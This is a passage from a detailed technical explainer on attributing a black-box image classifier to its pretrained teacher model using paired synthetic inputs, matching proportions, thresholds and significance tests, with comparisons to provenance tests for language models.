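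Similar architecture and more data appear to increase the overlap too. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, ResNet18 and ResNet34 generally scored high with each other. They also trained a ResNet18 on progressively larger parts of CIFAR10, from 5,000 to 45,000 images. Each version shared more invariances with the one before it, until the gains levelled off. A fixed first stage may have a similar effect. Feather and colleagues' sound-recognition networks all began with the same simulation of the inner ear, and metamers from the standard sound network transferred better to the other sound networks than metamers from the standard visual network did to other visual networks.

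Other evidence suggests that the differences persist. Five of Feather and colleagues' ten standard visual networks were trained on larger datasets, and people still could not recognise their late-stage metamers. The same was true of networks trained without category labels. Fu and colleagues' six candidates included two ResNet34s and two ResNet50s from different suppliers, as well as OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, which uses a newer design called a vision transformer. They report no false identifications, so the pairs were specific enough for that small pool.

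These results suggest that the risk depends on how the candidates were made, with adversarial training and close family resemblance the main concerns. They do not show a steady trend towards shared invariances. Nanda and colleagues' figures come from small networks trained on CIFAR10, so the exact percentages may not apply to teachers trained on ImageNet or on the much larger image collections used for newer models. *What Happens During Finetuning of Vision Transformers* (2023) applies the same measure to a newer design, tracking which invariances a vision transformer keeps or loses in further training.

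A tester can easily measure the overlap within a particular pool instead of relying on these general findings. After making a pair on one candidate, the tester can run both images through each of the others and compare the distance between their feature vectors with the distance between those of two random photos. The tester can then discard any pair that also matches on another candidate before querying the student. This takes very little computation compared with the 30,000 steps needed to make each image. Chen and colleagues describe checking a pair on the candidate used to make it, but not on the others. The comparison can't show whether a pair would also match on a teacher outside the pool.

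If two candidates are very similar, the tester can build the difference into the search. Nanda and colleagues describe an objective that makes the images match on one network, F_A, while pushing them apart on another, F_B:

$$L(x') = \lVert F_A(x') - F_A(x) \rVert_2 - \lVert F_B(x') - F_B(x) \rVert_2$$

With images made this way, the STIR score fell below 0.1 even for the two adversarially trained networks that had scored about 0.94. Nanda and colleagues used the objective to study the worst case, not to identify a student's teacher, but the result suggests that a tester with the weights of both candidates can make pairs that tell them apart. Such a pair might not distinguish A from a third candidate, so a larger pool would need more terms in the objective or separate pairs for each comparison.

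### Why the match should be at a deep layer

The tester has to choose the layer at which the two images should match. When Chen and colleagues matched a photo of an aeroplane at an early block, the synthetic input still showed an aeroplane, but when they used a late block, it looked like abstract noise. At the input layer itself, the only perfect match is a copy of the photo, and every student gives a copy the same label as the original.

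Matching features at an early layer leaves much less freedom to change the pixels. In Caffenet, the image has 154,587 values, the second convolutional layer produces 186,624, and the late layer FC7 produces only 4,096. When Sabour and colleagues altered photos by at most 10 per pixel value, they reduced the distance to the guide's features to 12% of its original size at FC7, but only to 66% at the second convolutional layer. The number of features doesn't fully explain this difference, since they got closer matches at the third convolutional layer than at a smaller layer before it.

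A network may have such invariances even without training. Sabour and colleagues repeated the experiment on versions of Caffenet with random weights, and again reduced the distance at FC7 to 12% with one way of choosing those weights. They concluded that the network's structure may be partly responsible. A tester should therefore be able to find matching images for most candidates, but needs a layer where those images are specific to the candidate's weights.

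Deep layers are better for this as well. Chen and colleagues explain that early layers detect edges, dots and textures, which are useful to any image network, while later layers combine them in ways that reflect what a particular teacher has learned. Nanda and colleagues likewise found that, in pairs of ResNet18s and pairs of VGG16s that differed only in their starting weights, the early layers shared more invariances than the late ones. After adversarial training, the overlap was almost equally high throughout the network, so using a deeper layer would help the tester little when the candidate teachers were trained this way.

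However, the two images should match at a layer that the student copied. Suppose candidate A has a second layer that doubles the first of its two inputs and adds the second. The photo (3, 1, 2) becomes (4, 2) and then 10. Another image, (1, 2, 4), becomes (3, 4) and then also 10. A student that copied both layers must give the two images the same label. A student that copied only the first layer passes (4, 2) and (3, 4) to its head, so it may give the images different labels even though A is its teacher.

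Choosing too early a layer does less damage to the true match than choosing too late a one. If two images give the same output at one layer, they give the same output at every later layer, because each layer's only input is the output of the layer before. A pair that matches at an early layer is therefore valid for any frozen student that copied at least that far, but it is more likely to match on students of other teachers. The best choice is the last layer the student copied, or the last one the tester can be confident it copied.

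A good match at that layer is not always possible. On a Caffenet fine-tuned to recognise photographic styles, Sabour and colleagues' search often failed to bring the features at FC7 close to the guide's, although it worked at the next layer. They suggest that fine-tuning had distorted the general image features at FC7. They also limited pixel changes, which made their task harder than a tester's, but a specialised candidate could still cause a similar problem. If the synthetic inputs made for it are still far from their targets after 30,000 steps, a low matching proportion may reflect poor pairs, so it is only weak evidence that the candidate was not the teacher.

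## Counting matching answers and naming the teacher

The tester then sends both images of each pair to the student and checks whether the two labels agree. The decision depends on how often they do.

### The matching proportion and the threshold

A candidate's matching proportion is the share of its pairs whose two images receive the same label:

$$P_{\text{match}} = \frac{\text{pairs with matching labels}}{\text{pairs sent}}$$

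Suppose a tester sends the shop's classifier 100 pairs for each of four candidates. The labels agree on 82 of the ResNet18 pairs, 31 of the DenseNet121 pairs, 22 of the VGG16 pairs and 12 of the AlexNet pairs. Chen and colleagues name the candidate with the highest proportion of matching pairs, which here is ResNet18. A pair counts as a match even if both labels are wrong.

For students whose teacher may not be in the pool, the researchers also set a threshold τ. If the highest proportion is below τ, the result is "no answer" (NULL in their notation), meaning that the student probably did not come from any model in the pool. For a student with c classes, the threshold is:

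$$\tau = \max\left(\frac{1.5}{c},\ 0.3\right)$$

A student that chose labels uniformly at random would give matching labels to 1/c of the pairs. The first term is 1.5 times that rate, or 0.75 for two classes, 0.5 for three and 0.375 for four. For five or more classes, the threshold is 0.3. Without that minimum, a candidate for a 100-class student would need only 2 matches in 100 pairs.

Chen and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.3 using students trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images in ten classes. They did not use this dataset in their main experiment, so they did not tune the threshold on the students they used to test it. But a threshold that works for ten clothing classes may not work for other tasks.

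In the example, DenseNet121's 0.31 also passes the threshold. If ResNet18 had been missing from the pool, the tester would have named DenseNet121.

The formula also does not account for the number of pairs or candidates. Suppose a wrong candidate's pairs match 20% of the time in the long run. It has about a 32% chance of reaching 0.3 by luck with 10 pairs, but only about a 1% chance with 100. In a pool of 1,000 such candidates with 100 pairs each, around ten would still reach 0.3. This does no harm if the true teacher is in the pool and scores higher than they do, but otherwise the tester will almost certainly name a wrong model.

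### How far the winner stands out

A candidate that wins by 51 matches is more convincing than one that wins by two. Chen and colleagues measure this with eccentricity, which they took from work by Narayanan and Shmatikov in 2009 on re-identifying people in anonymised social networks. If v is the list of matching proportions, its eccentricity is the gap between the highest and second-highest values, divided by the standard deviation of the whole list:

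$$E(v) = \frac{\max(v) - \max_2(v)}{\sigma(v)}$$

For the shop's classifier, the gap is 0.82 − 0.31 = 0.51. The four proportions have a mean of 0.3675 and a standard deviation of 0.27, so the eccentricity is 0.51 / 0.27, or about 1.9. If DenseNet121 had matched on 75 pairs instead of 31, the eccentricity would have been only 0.2. (These figures use the standard deviation that divides by the number of candidates. Dividing by one fewer, as many statistics programs do by default, would turn the 1.9 into 1.6.)

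Eccentricity can't replace the threshold, because it measures only relative differences. Proportions of 0.082, 0.031, 0.022 and 0.012 would also give an eccentricity of 1.9, although the best candidate would have matched on only about 8% of its pairs. Eccentricity also depends on the size of the pool. Its maximum for n candidates is n/√(n − 1), which is 2.3 for four candidates, 2.9 for seven and 10 for 100, so 1.9 is high for a pool of four but low for a pool of 100.

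The researchers' other measure is the entropy of the matched labels, which indicates how varied they are. It uses only the pairs that matched for the winning candidate. If p_k is the share of those pairs with label k, then:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Suppose the student labelled 40 of ResNet18's 82 matching pairs "shoe", 20 "slipper", 12 "handbag" and 10 "kettle". The entropy of these labels is 1.78 bits, out of a possible 3.32 for ten classes. If the student had labelled 80 of the pairs "shoe" and two "slipper", the entropy would be only 0.17 bits. The matching proportion is 0.82 in both cases, but the second result is much weaker evidence, because a student that labels almost everything "shoe" will produce matches for any candidate.

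Chen and colleagues use eccentricity and entropy to judge how much confidence a result deserves. They set no minimum for either, so the answer depends only on the matching proportions and the threshold.

### The main experiment of 2022

Chen and colleagues built 126 students, three with different heads for each pairing of their seven candidate teachers with six datasets. In the main experiment, they froze the copied layers and trained only the heads. The table shows the tasks and the students' accuracy on them, given as the lowest and highest averages among the seven teachers.

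| Dataset | What the student returns | Training images | Students | Accuracy | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs-vs-Cats | One of 2 labels | 20,000 | 21 | 95.17–99.00% | 0.75 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | One of 10 labels | 60,000 | 21 | 96.40–99.30% | 0.3 |
| STL10 (photos of objects and animals) | One of 10 labels | 5,000 | 21 | 75.55–96.80% | 0.3 |
| CIFAR10 (small photos) | One of 10 labels | 50,000 | 21 | 62.35–91.80% | 0.3 |
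| CIFAR100 (small photos) | One of 100 labels | 50,000 | 21 | 29.30–68.42% | 0.3 |
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | 40 yes-or-no attributes | 50,000 | 21 | 85.59–88.27% | Unclear |

The researchers made 100 pairs for each candidate from photos in VOC2012, a public image collection, and sent all 700 pairs to every student. The candidate with the highest proportion of matching answers was the true teacher in all 126 cases.

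These include 36 students built from the two AlexNets, 18 from PyTorch's version and 18 from PyTorchCV's. The method distinguished the two every time, even though they have the same architecture. The two suppliers had trained them separately, so this is an easier test than distinguishing a model from a slightly modified copy.

Teachers were harder to tell apart for the two-class students than for the CIFAR100 students. With the three CIFAR100 students built on ResNet18, ResNet18's pairs matched 97%, 99% and 99% of the time. With the three Dogs-vs-Cats students built on VGG16, VGG19's pairs matched 66%, 76% and 86% of the time, compared with 13%, 4% and 8% for the CIFAR100 students built on VGG16. Two of those Dogs-vs-Cats scores are above the 75% threshold, so the tester would probably have given a wrong answer if VGG16 had not been in the pool.

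The researchers also tried matching the feature vectors at earlier points in the network. They report 100% accuracy whether they matched at the end of the last copied block, the second-last or the third-last, with lower eccentricity at the earlier blocks. But when they tried to identify the teachers of 21 undefended CIFAR10 students, as a baseline for testing defences, they got all 21 right using the last block, 20 using the second-last and 15 using the third-last. These appear to be the same 21 frozen CIFAR10 students as in the main experiment, because their average accuracy is also 77.5%. The researchers do not explain why the results of the two experiments differ. Both experiments support using the last block, but the second weakens the claim that earlier blocks work just as well.

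### When the true teacher is not in the pool

Choosing the best of seven candidates is easier when one of them must be right. To test the threshold, Chen and colleagues also ran the method on students for which "no answer" was the only correct result:

| Type of model | Number tested | "No answer" | Wrongly given a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from a teacher outside the pool | 18 | 13 (72.2%) | 5 (27.8%) |
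| Trained from scratch | 36 | 31 (86.1%) | 5 (13.9%) |
| Total | 54 | 44 (81.5%) | 10 (18.5%) |

Nearly one in five of these models was therefore attributed to a teacher it didn't have. The teacher missing from the candidates was GoogLeNet. The higher error rate for its students might reflect features GoogLeNet shares with the candidates, since they all learned from ImageNet, but 18 students are too few to be sure that the two rates really differ.

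These errors matter more than the perfect score when a tester has an open pool. Suppose the method always identifies a teacher in the pool, as it did in the main experiment, and wrongly names one for 27.8% of students whose teacher is elsewhere. The share of named teachers that are correct then depends on how complete the pool is:

| Students whose teacher is in the pool | Correctly named, per 100 students | Wrongly named, per 100 students | Share of named teachers that are correct |
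|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 3 | 97% |
| 50% | 50 | 14 | 78% |
| 10% | 10 | 25 | 29% |

A tester checking a customer of a platform with six built-in teachers probably has a case near the top of this table. A tester who has downloaded seven popular models and picked an unknown classifier from the internet could have one near the bottom. The percentages are rough because they rest on only five errors, all involving GoogLeNet.

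Raising the threshold would remove some of the wrong answers. It would lose few correct ones for students such as the CIFAR100 ones built on ResNet18, whose true teacher matched at least 97% of the time. But fine-tuned students can match their true teacher much less often, so a higher threshold would leave more of them with no answer. The best setting depends on whether a wrong answer is worse than no answer. Someone who intends to accuse a company of breaking a licence needs a higher threshold than someone who only wants a shortlist to investigate.

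### How many pairs the tester needs, and which photos

Chen and colleagues repeated the test with fewer pairs, and with handwritten digits from MNIST, faces from CelebA and random noise as probing inputs instead of VOC2012 images. The table gives the share of the 126 students whose teacher they identified correctly by choosing the candidate with the highest matching proportion.

| Pairs per candidate | Total queries | VOC2012 photos | MNIST digits | CelebA faces | Random noise |
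|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 39.68% | 42.06% | 45.24% | 19.84% |
| 2 | 28 | 61.11% | 57.94% | 57.94% | 29.37% |
| 5 | 70 | 84.13% | 69.84% | 80.95% | 42.06% |
| 10 | 140 | 95.24% | 80.95% | 89.68% | 50.79% |
| 20 | 280 | 97.62% | 84.92% | 96.83% | 57.14% |
| 50 | 700 | 100% | 90.48% | 99.21% | 62.70% |
| 100 | 1,400 | 100% | 96.03% | 100% | 65.08% |

Guessing would be right one time in seven, or 14.3%. With VOC2012 photos, one pair per candidate does better than that, and ten pairs per candidate identify 120 of the 126 teachers. Going from 10 pairs to 50 takes another 560 queries and identifies the remaining six.

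One pair is rarely enough because every matching proportion is then either 0 or 1, and several candidates can tie for first. Suppose the true teacher's pair always matches and each of the six wrong candidates' pairs matches half the time. A tester who chose at random among the tied candidates would be right 28% of the time. As the number of pairs grows, a wrong candidate becomes less likely to match on all of them.

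More classes help for the same reason. Even a balanced two-class student will often give two unrelated feature vectors the same label, but such coincidences should be much rarer with 100 classes. A student with many classes also divides its feature vectors more finely, so a mismatch between the two images is more likely to change the label. Chen and colleagues found that eccentricity and entropy were generally higher in tests of CIFAR100 students than in tests of students trained on simpler tasks. The shop's ten-class student would therefore be easier to test than one that only separated shoes from everything else.

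The choice of photos affects how many of those classes the student assigns. When Chen and colleagues sent MNIST digits to the MNIST students, they got varied labels and identified all 21 teachers with 100 pairs. The five errors in the last row of the MNIST column must therefore all come from the other 105 students, which had not learned to tell digits apart.

But the images don't have to resemble the student's task. CelebA faces did as well as VOC2012 photos at 100 pairs, although only 21 of the 126 students were trained to classify faces. Ordinary photos of varied subjects are a sensible default for a tester who knows nothing about the student.

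Random noise did much worse, and doubling the number of pairs from 50 to 100 only raised the number of correct answers from 79 to 82. The students often put all the noise images in one class, so an extra pair usually added no new information. When there are many matches but the entropy is close to zero, the tester should change the photos before sending more pairs.

### How much weight the 126 correct answers can bear

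The 126 students are not independent, so their perfect score is weaker evidence than 126 independent successes would be. If they were independent, 2.4% would be a reasonable upper limit on the error rate, because a true rate of 2.4% would produce a perfect score only about 5% of the time. But the students come in groups of three that differ only in their heads, and each teacher accounts for 18 of them. Every student was also tested on the same pairs, so an unusually good or bad set of pairs for one candidate would affect many results at once.

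If the three heads are so similar that each group counts as one case, there are 42 cases and the upper limit rises to about 7%. If the result depends mainly on the teacher, there are only seven cases and the limit is about 35%. The appropriate limit is probably between these two, since the task clearly affects how well the method works. The experiment shows that the method works reliably on these seven teachers, but it gives much less information about how often it would fail on other teachers.

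Each of the 21 CelebA students returns 40 yes-or-no answers, such as whether the person is smiling or wearing glasses. Together, these can carry up to 40 bits of information, compared with 3.3 for a ten-class label. Chen and colleagues define a match as two identical API responses but do not explain how they applied this to 40 attributes. The most literal reading is that all 40 answers must agree, but Chen and colleagues could also have counted matches for each attribute separately and taken an average.

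If two unrelated feature vectors gave the same answer for each attribute 90% of the time, independently of the other attributes, all 40 answers would agree in only 1.5% of pairs. A wrong candidate would then score about 0.015, but it would score 0.9 if the researchers had averaged across the attributes. It is also unclear what c should be in the threshold formula, because the student gives 40 separate answers instead of choosing one of c classes.

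Whichever counting method was used, these 21 students gave the tester more than a top-1 label. Without them, the label-only result is still perfect, at 105 correct out of 105. The GoogLeNet result is harder to adjust. If the 18 students included three for each of the six datasets, as the number suggests, 15 of them returned a single label. Up to three of the five errors could have come from CelebA students, so the error rate for the other 15 is between 13% and 33%.

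Frozen copying also makes the test easier, and a real developer would probably not have chosen it for some of these tasks. The frozen CIFAR100 students built from PyTorch's AlexNet averaged 30.71% accuracy. When the researchers also trained the last copied block, the average rose to 57.86%. A company with CIFAR100's 50,000 training images would have had good reason to train that block too. The 126 out of 126 result therefore applies best to developers with little data or a task close to the teacher's.

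### Evidence from newer models

All eight teachers in the 2022 experiments, including GoogLeNet, are convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Developers can now also start from vision transformers and models trained on far larger image collections. No published study appears to have repeated the label-only experiment with such models, so its success rate on them is unknown.

The closest later test is by Fu and colleagues, who built 18 image-classification services from their six candidate extractors and three datasets. Only one extractor, CLIP, is a vision transformer, so only three services had a vision transformer as their teacher. Fu and colleagues made their images differently than in the 2022 experiment and used a different decision rule, so their test does not repeat it.

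That rule converts each candidate's score into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average score of all the candidates. Fu and colleagues name a candidate only if it alone has a z-score above 1.7. Their rule therefore depends on how unusual the best score is within the pool, whereas Chen and colleagues' threshold applies to the score on its own.

The two rules can disagree. If the tester applied the z-score rule to the shop's matching proportions, ResNet18 would score (0.82 − 0.3675) / 0.27, or about 1.68, and the result would be "no answer". This is largely because the pool is small. No candidate in a pool of four can score above 1.73, while the maximum in a pool of six is 2.24, which leaves more room above the cut-off. A tester using either rule should check that it suits the pool's size. Fu and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 services after removing the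 correct extractor from the candidates, which is the right test for an open pool.

The more recent *UniReFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a test for the owner of a protected vision model. It covers cases where someone gives the model a new head for a different kind of task and lightly fine-tunes it, for example to turn a classifier into an object detector. The test uses groups of images instead of pairs. The owner optimises each group so that the protected model responds similarly to all the images in it, while independently trained reference classifiers respond to them differently. To test a suspect model, the owner measures how consistent its responses are within each group, combines the results into one score and compares that score with a threshold.

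Chen and colleagues' 2022 method worked on students with new heads, although all of them were classifiers. It is therefore an exception to Geng and colleagues' statement that existing fingerprinting methods mostly assume the suspect has kept its original head. The more useful difference between the two methods is that *UniReFP* uses reference classifiers, which make mismatches on other networks part of the search and should reduce wrong accusations. But *UniReFP* does not choose between several possible teachers, so its results don't show how well the 2022 decision rule would work on current models.

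A tester can find this out for a particular pool by building students with known teachers. The tester already has the candidates' weights, and training a small head on frozen layers can take less than a minute. Running the test on these students shows how often it finds the right teacher. Repeating the test with each teacher removed from the pool in turn shows how often it names a wrong one. The tester can then set the threshold to suit the candidates, the number of classes and the number of pairs.

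## False matches and how much a statistical test can establish

A false match occurs when a student built on another teacher gives both images of a pair the same label. False matches can be common when the student has few classes. In the 2022 experiment, VGG19's pairs matched at rates of 0.66 to 0.86 on the three Dogs-vs-Cats students built from VGG16, but at no more than 0.13 on the three CIFAR100 students with the same teacher.

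All six students contained the same frozen VGG16 layers, so a given pair produced the same two feature vectors in each. The CIFAR100 heads usually gave the two vectors different labels, so the vectors can't have been nearly identical. The cat-or-dog heads had only two labels and often gave both vectors the same one.

Chance can produce rates this high if the student favours one label. Suppose it gives label k to a share p_k of all images, and the two images in a pair have nothing to do with each other. They will then match with probability

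$$\sum_k p_k^2$$

The probability that two images get the same label by chance is 0.5 when the student has two equally common labels. It rises to 0.66 if the student puts about 78% of images in one class, and to 0.86 at about 92%. Adding classes barely lowers this probability if the student rarely uses them. AlexNet's pairs matched at a rate of 0.86 on a ten-class MNIST student built from VGG19, the rate expected by chance if the student labeled about 93% of the images as the same digit.

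Chen and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. Many of the images, especially the synthetic ones, don't resemble anything the student has learned to recognise, so it may put two of them in the same class even when their features are very different. In the extreme case, if a model outputs "1" for every image, no number of queries can identify its teacher.

### Counting matches outside the most common label

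To address this, Chen and colleagues ignore the label that appears most often among the matching pairs and call the remaining matches the supporting set. In the earlier example, the shop's classifier gave matching labels to 82 of ResNet18's pairs, 40 of them "shoe", which leaves 42 supporting matches. If 80 of the 82 had been "shoe", only two would remain. The model that always outputs "1" has no supporting matches.

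The researchers then test a null hypothesis, the assumption that a statistical test tries to reject. Here it is that the student is a "random classifier", which divides images among its classes without having learned anything about them. The argument has four steps:

1. Number the classes from the most to the least probable. The probabilities add up to 1, so the second class can't have a probability above 1/2, and neither can any class after it.
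2. Take the labels of the photos as given. The probability that a random classifier gives the synthetic inputs exactly the labels observed is the product of those labels' probabilities.
3. Drop the factors for the pairs that didn't match and for the matches in the most probable class. No factor is greater than 1, so dropping some can't make the product smaller.
4. The K factors that remain are each at most 1/2, so

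$$\Pr(\text{observed labels}) \le \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^K$$

The tester doesn't know which class is most probable, but can instead find the most common label among the matches and remove every match that has it. This removes at least as many matches as the most probable class contributed, so the supporting set is never larger than K.

For a significance level of 1%, Chen and colleagues require (1/2)^K to be at most 0.01, where K is the number of supporting matches. Six give 0.016 and seven give 0.008, so the minimum is seven. A two-class student needs at least 14 matching pairs to pass, because the label removed accounts for at least half of them. A student with ten or 100 classes could pass with eight.

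As before, the tester picks the candidate with the most matches, but now accepts it only if it has at least seven. Otherwise the tester sends more pairs and tries again until the query budget runs out. The table shows how many results the tester accepted among the 126 students whose teacher was in the pool.

| Pairs per candidate | VOC2012 photos | MNIST digits | CelebA faces | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
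| 5 or fewer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 32 | 19 | 3 | 0 |
| 20 | 97 | 52 | 87 | 16 |
| 50 | 125 | 96 | 117 | 36 |
| 100 | 126 | 114 | 122 | 41 |

Every result the check accepted identified the right teacher. At 100 pairs, the original method made five errors with MNIST digits and 44 with random noise, and the check rejected all 49. With noise, it also rejected 41 correct answers, accepting only 41 of the 126 results.

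This is good evidence that the check works as a filter when the true teacher is a candidate. Chen and colleagues don't report how the check would have handled the ten models that the original method incorrectly attributed to a teacher. It might not have removed many of them. A ten-class student must match on at least 30 of 100 pairs to pass the threshold. With 30 matches, the check would reject the result only if at least 24 of them had the same label.

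### Why the 1% level is misleading

The proof bounds the probability of one exact sequence of labels, whereas a significance test normally uses a p-value, the probability under the null hypothesis of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The two probabilities are very different. Any particular sequence of 100 fair coin tosses has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰, so a probability that low is not by itself evidence of a biased coin.

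The following calculation, which Chen and colleagues do not make, needs only the binomial distribution. Suppose a student gives each image one of two labels at random with equal probability. With 100 pairs, it will produce about 50 matches, of which about 22 fall outside the more common label. It needs only seven matches outside that label to pass, so it will fail less than twice in a million tests. A test with a real 1% error rate would pass it once in 100 tries.

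A simple alternative is to count all the matches and require a total that chance would produce at most 1% of the time. The table gives the minimum number of matches for 100 pairs if the tester knows how often the student uses each label. The last column accounts for the tester picking the best of seven candidates, any of which could reach the minimum by chance.

| Labels of a random student | Matches expected | Supporting matches expected (7 needed) | Matches needed at 1%, one candidate | Matches needed at 1%, best of seven |
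|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, equally common | 50 | 22 | 63 | 66 |
| Ten, equally common | 10 | 7 | 19 | 21 |
| Two, split 90% to 10% | 82 | 1 | 91 | 93 |

The check works on the students in the last row, the kind the supporting set was designed for. It would reject nearly all of them, although they match on 82% of pairs. So the check is useful for detecting a lack of variety in the labels, but its pass mark of seven doesn't correspond to a 1% error rate.

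The proof gives a valid test if every pair matches. No result could then be more extreme, so the probability of the observed labels is also the p-value. The frozen CIFAR100 students built on ResNet18 came close, with 97% to 99% of ResNet18's pairs matching. When only half the pairs match, there are about 10²⁹ ways to choose which half, and the proof counts only one.

The fixed pass mark also becomes easier to reach as the tester sends more pairs. In the shop example, DenseNet121, a wrong candidate, matched on 31% of its pairs. If half of those matches were outside the most common label, it would have seven supporting matches after about 45 pairs. Sending more pairs whenever the check fails therefore helps wrong candidates pass, not only the right one.

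Even a correctly calculated p-value would only rule out a random classifier, and few testers will suspect a working product of being random. A Dogs-vs-Cats student built on VGG16 isn't random, so rejecting the null hypothesis would be correct but wouldn't show that VGG19 was the teacher. The proof also treats the labels as independent draws, whereas a real network tends to give similar images the same label. A wrong candidate can therefore do better than chance just by sharing some invariances with the true teacher.

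### Better comparisons: shuffled labels and control students

A tester who doesn't know how often the student uses each label can still calculate a p-value from the student's answers. The tester keeps the photos' labels in place, shuffles the synthetic inputs' labels and counts the matches again, repeating this several thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with at least as many matches as the real pairing. Shuffling doesn't change how often each label appears, so a student's preference for one label doesn't by itself produce a low p-value.

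Suppose a two-class student labels 80 of 100 photos "shoe" and 20 "slipper", and labels 90 of the synthetic inputs "shoe" and 10 "slipper". Shuffling gives 74 matches on average. If the real pairing gives 76, the candidate passes the 0.75 threshold for two classes, but about 32% of shuffles give at least as many matches. If the real pairing gives 82, only about 0.4% of shuffles do. The supporting set would contain three matches in the first case and six in the second, so Chen and colleagues' check would reject both. The check can therefore be too strict, as in the second case, as well as too lenient.

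A low p-value from shuffling shows that the photos tend to share labels with their own synthetic inputs. The true teacher should produce this result, but a related network could too. For example, Nanda and colleagues' separately trained ResNet18s agreed on 35–52% of synthetic images, well above the 10% expected by chance. With 100 pairs, agreement at those rates would almost always produce a very low p-value, even though neither network is the other's teacher.

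To rule this out, the tester needs to build control students from other teachers for a similar task. If ResNet18 is the suspected teacher, the tester runs ResNet18's pairs on the controls and checks whether the suspect student matches more often than the controls do. The controls run on the tester's own computer, so this takes no extra queries to the API.

Suppose a tester suspects that a cat-or-dog classifier came from VGG19 and finds that 80% of VGG19's pairs match, which passes the threshold of 0.75. One of the three VGG16 students in the 2022 experiment reached 86%, so a tester who had included those students as controls would know that 80% is not unusual for a student of a different teacher.

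The comparison can also give a p-value. If the suspect didn't come from the candidate and is otherwise like the controls, the suspect and each control are equally likely to have the highest matching proportion. With 19 controls, the suspect would come first by chance 5% of the time, so a tester who wants a 1% level needs 99 controls. Several controls from the same teacher aren't fully independent, because they share nearly all their weights. If each teacher counts only once, a tester with seven candidates has six other teachers to build controls from, and the p-value can't be lower than 1 in 7, or about 14%.

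The p-value also depends on how well the controls represent the suspect. The controls should have the same number of classes as the suspect and similar training images, and their teachers should include the models most closely related to the candidate. If the suspect only distinguishes cats from dogs but the controls sort images into 100 classes, an 80% match for the suspect would look far more remarkable than it is.

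### Three methods with stated error rates

Research on language models has gone further in stating how often a test of a model's origin may be wrong. These models produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. Three recent methods are in Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, and Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*. Their guarantees cover different kinds of error:

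| Method | Guarantee | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | At most a 5% chance that random variation in the prompts makes the candidate look more similar to the suspect than the controls are | Similarity above that of the controls means derivation |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | A model independent of the training run gets a p-value of 1% or less at most 1% of the time | The developer shuffled the training data at random and recorded the order |
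| Qiu and colleagues | With enough prompts, the list of suspected sources includes every true source at least 95% of the time | True sources are more similar to the suspect than other models are |

**Comparison with control models.** Nikolić and colleagues send the same random prompts to the suspect model, the candidate and a set of unrelated control models. For each prompt, they check whether the candidate's and each control's next token matches the suspect's. They then use a standard test for comparing proportions to see whether the candidate matches the suspect significantly more often than each control does. The Holm–Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false finding across all the comparisons at 5% or less. With m controls, it requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.05/m, the next at most 0.05/(m − 1), and so on.

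The statistical guarantee applies to similarity, and the researchers say they can't bound the error in inferring derivation from similarity. Two unrelated medical models might give similar answers because they learned from similar material. If all the controls were general-purpose models, this resemblance would look like evidence that one medical model was derived from the other.

They measured the combined error on two collections totaling more than 600 models. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the derivations they reported were real (precision), and they found 80–90% of the real ones (recall). On the more varied collection, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised recall from 0.56 to 0.77 but lowered precision from 0.95 to 0.92. With a larger sample, the test can detect smaller similarities, including real ones that have nothing to do with derivation. For the same reason, a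 tester of image classifiers can't remove false matches between related teachers by sending more pairs.

The choice of controls mattered more. With four controls chosen at random, precision was 55% on the collection of general-purpose models and below 10% on the more varied collection. A random set of four often included no model similar to the one being tested, such as another coding model when testing a coding model.

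Kuditipudi and colleagues found that two independently trained models can agree more often than a model and its fine-tuned version. The language models Pythia-1.4b and Pythia-1.4b-deduped were trained separately on almost the same text, a collection called the Pile, with duplicate documents removed for the second model. They agreed on 79.8% of next tokens. One model fine-tuned from Pythia-1.4b agreed with it on only 77.1%, and another agreed on 82.1%, so no single cut-off could separate the derived models from the independent one.

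The ten controls, taken from Nikolić and colleagues' study, agreed with Pythia-1.4b on at most 64.5% of tokens. Compared with these controls, the independent model looked related to Pythia-1.4b, with a p-value of about 0.00001. Kuditipudi and colleagues used extracts from the Pile as prompts, whereas Nikolić and colleagues used random ones, so the exact rates might not carry over. But the p-value was misleading because none of the controls resembled Pythia-1.4b as closely as a model trained on the same data does. The teachers in the 2022 image experiment were all trained on ImageNet, so their controls should be too.

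**The order of the training data.** Kuditipudi and colleagues' own method avoids this problem. It relies on what they call "palimpsestic" memorisation, the tendency of a language model to memorise examples from late in its training slightly better than early ones. A suspect model that comes from a particular training run should therefore assign slightly higher probabilities to the later examples from that run. The developer tests for this by calculating the correlation between the probability the suspect assigns to each example and the example's position in the training order.

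Even if a separately trained model learned from exactly the same text, it couldn't have learned the random order in which another developer's model saw it, so any correlation with that order would be due to chance. The developer can get a p-value by comparing the real order's correlation with those of many random orders. This p-value is exact whatever the training data contains, and it doesn't depend on choosing good controls.

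The correlations are small, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of data. The p-value was at most about 1 in 100 million for all but six of the more than 40 fine-tuned models tested. The test gave p-values above 0.1 for six models that had not been trained on either of the two orders. It also gave strong evidence that one public model, Pythia-2.8b-deduped, was trained on the version of the Pile with duplicates, despite its name and documentation.

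The guarantee covers only false accusations. Some fine-tuned models with about 1.4 billion parameters went undetected, and one had a p-value of 0.64. A low p-value also doesn't prove that anyone copied weights, because a model trained on another model's answers would not be independent of that other model's training run either.

A tester can't easily use this method to identify an image classifier's teacher. It requires the teacher's training order, which an outsider is unlikely to have. It also requires the probability that the suspect model gives to each original training answer, which a student with a new head can't provide because it no longer has the teacher's classes. Kuditipudi and colleagues got a p-value of 0.00016 from generated text without using probabilities, but they used three million samples, and the model still had its original vocabulary.

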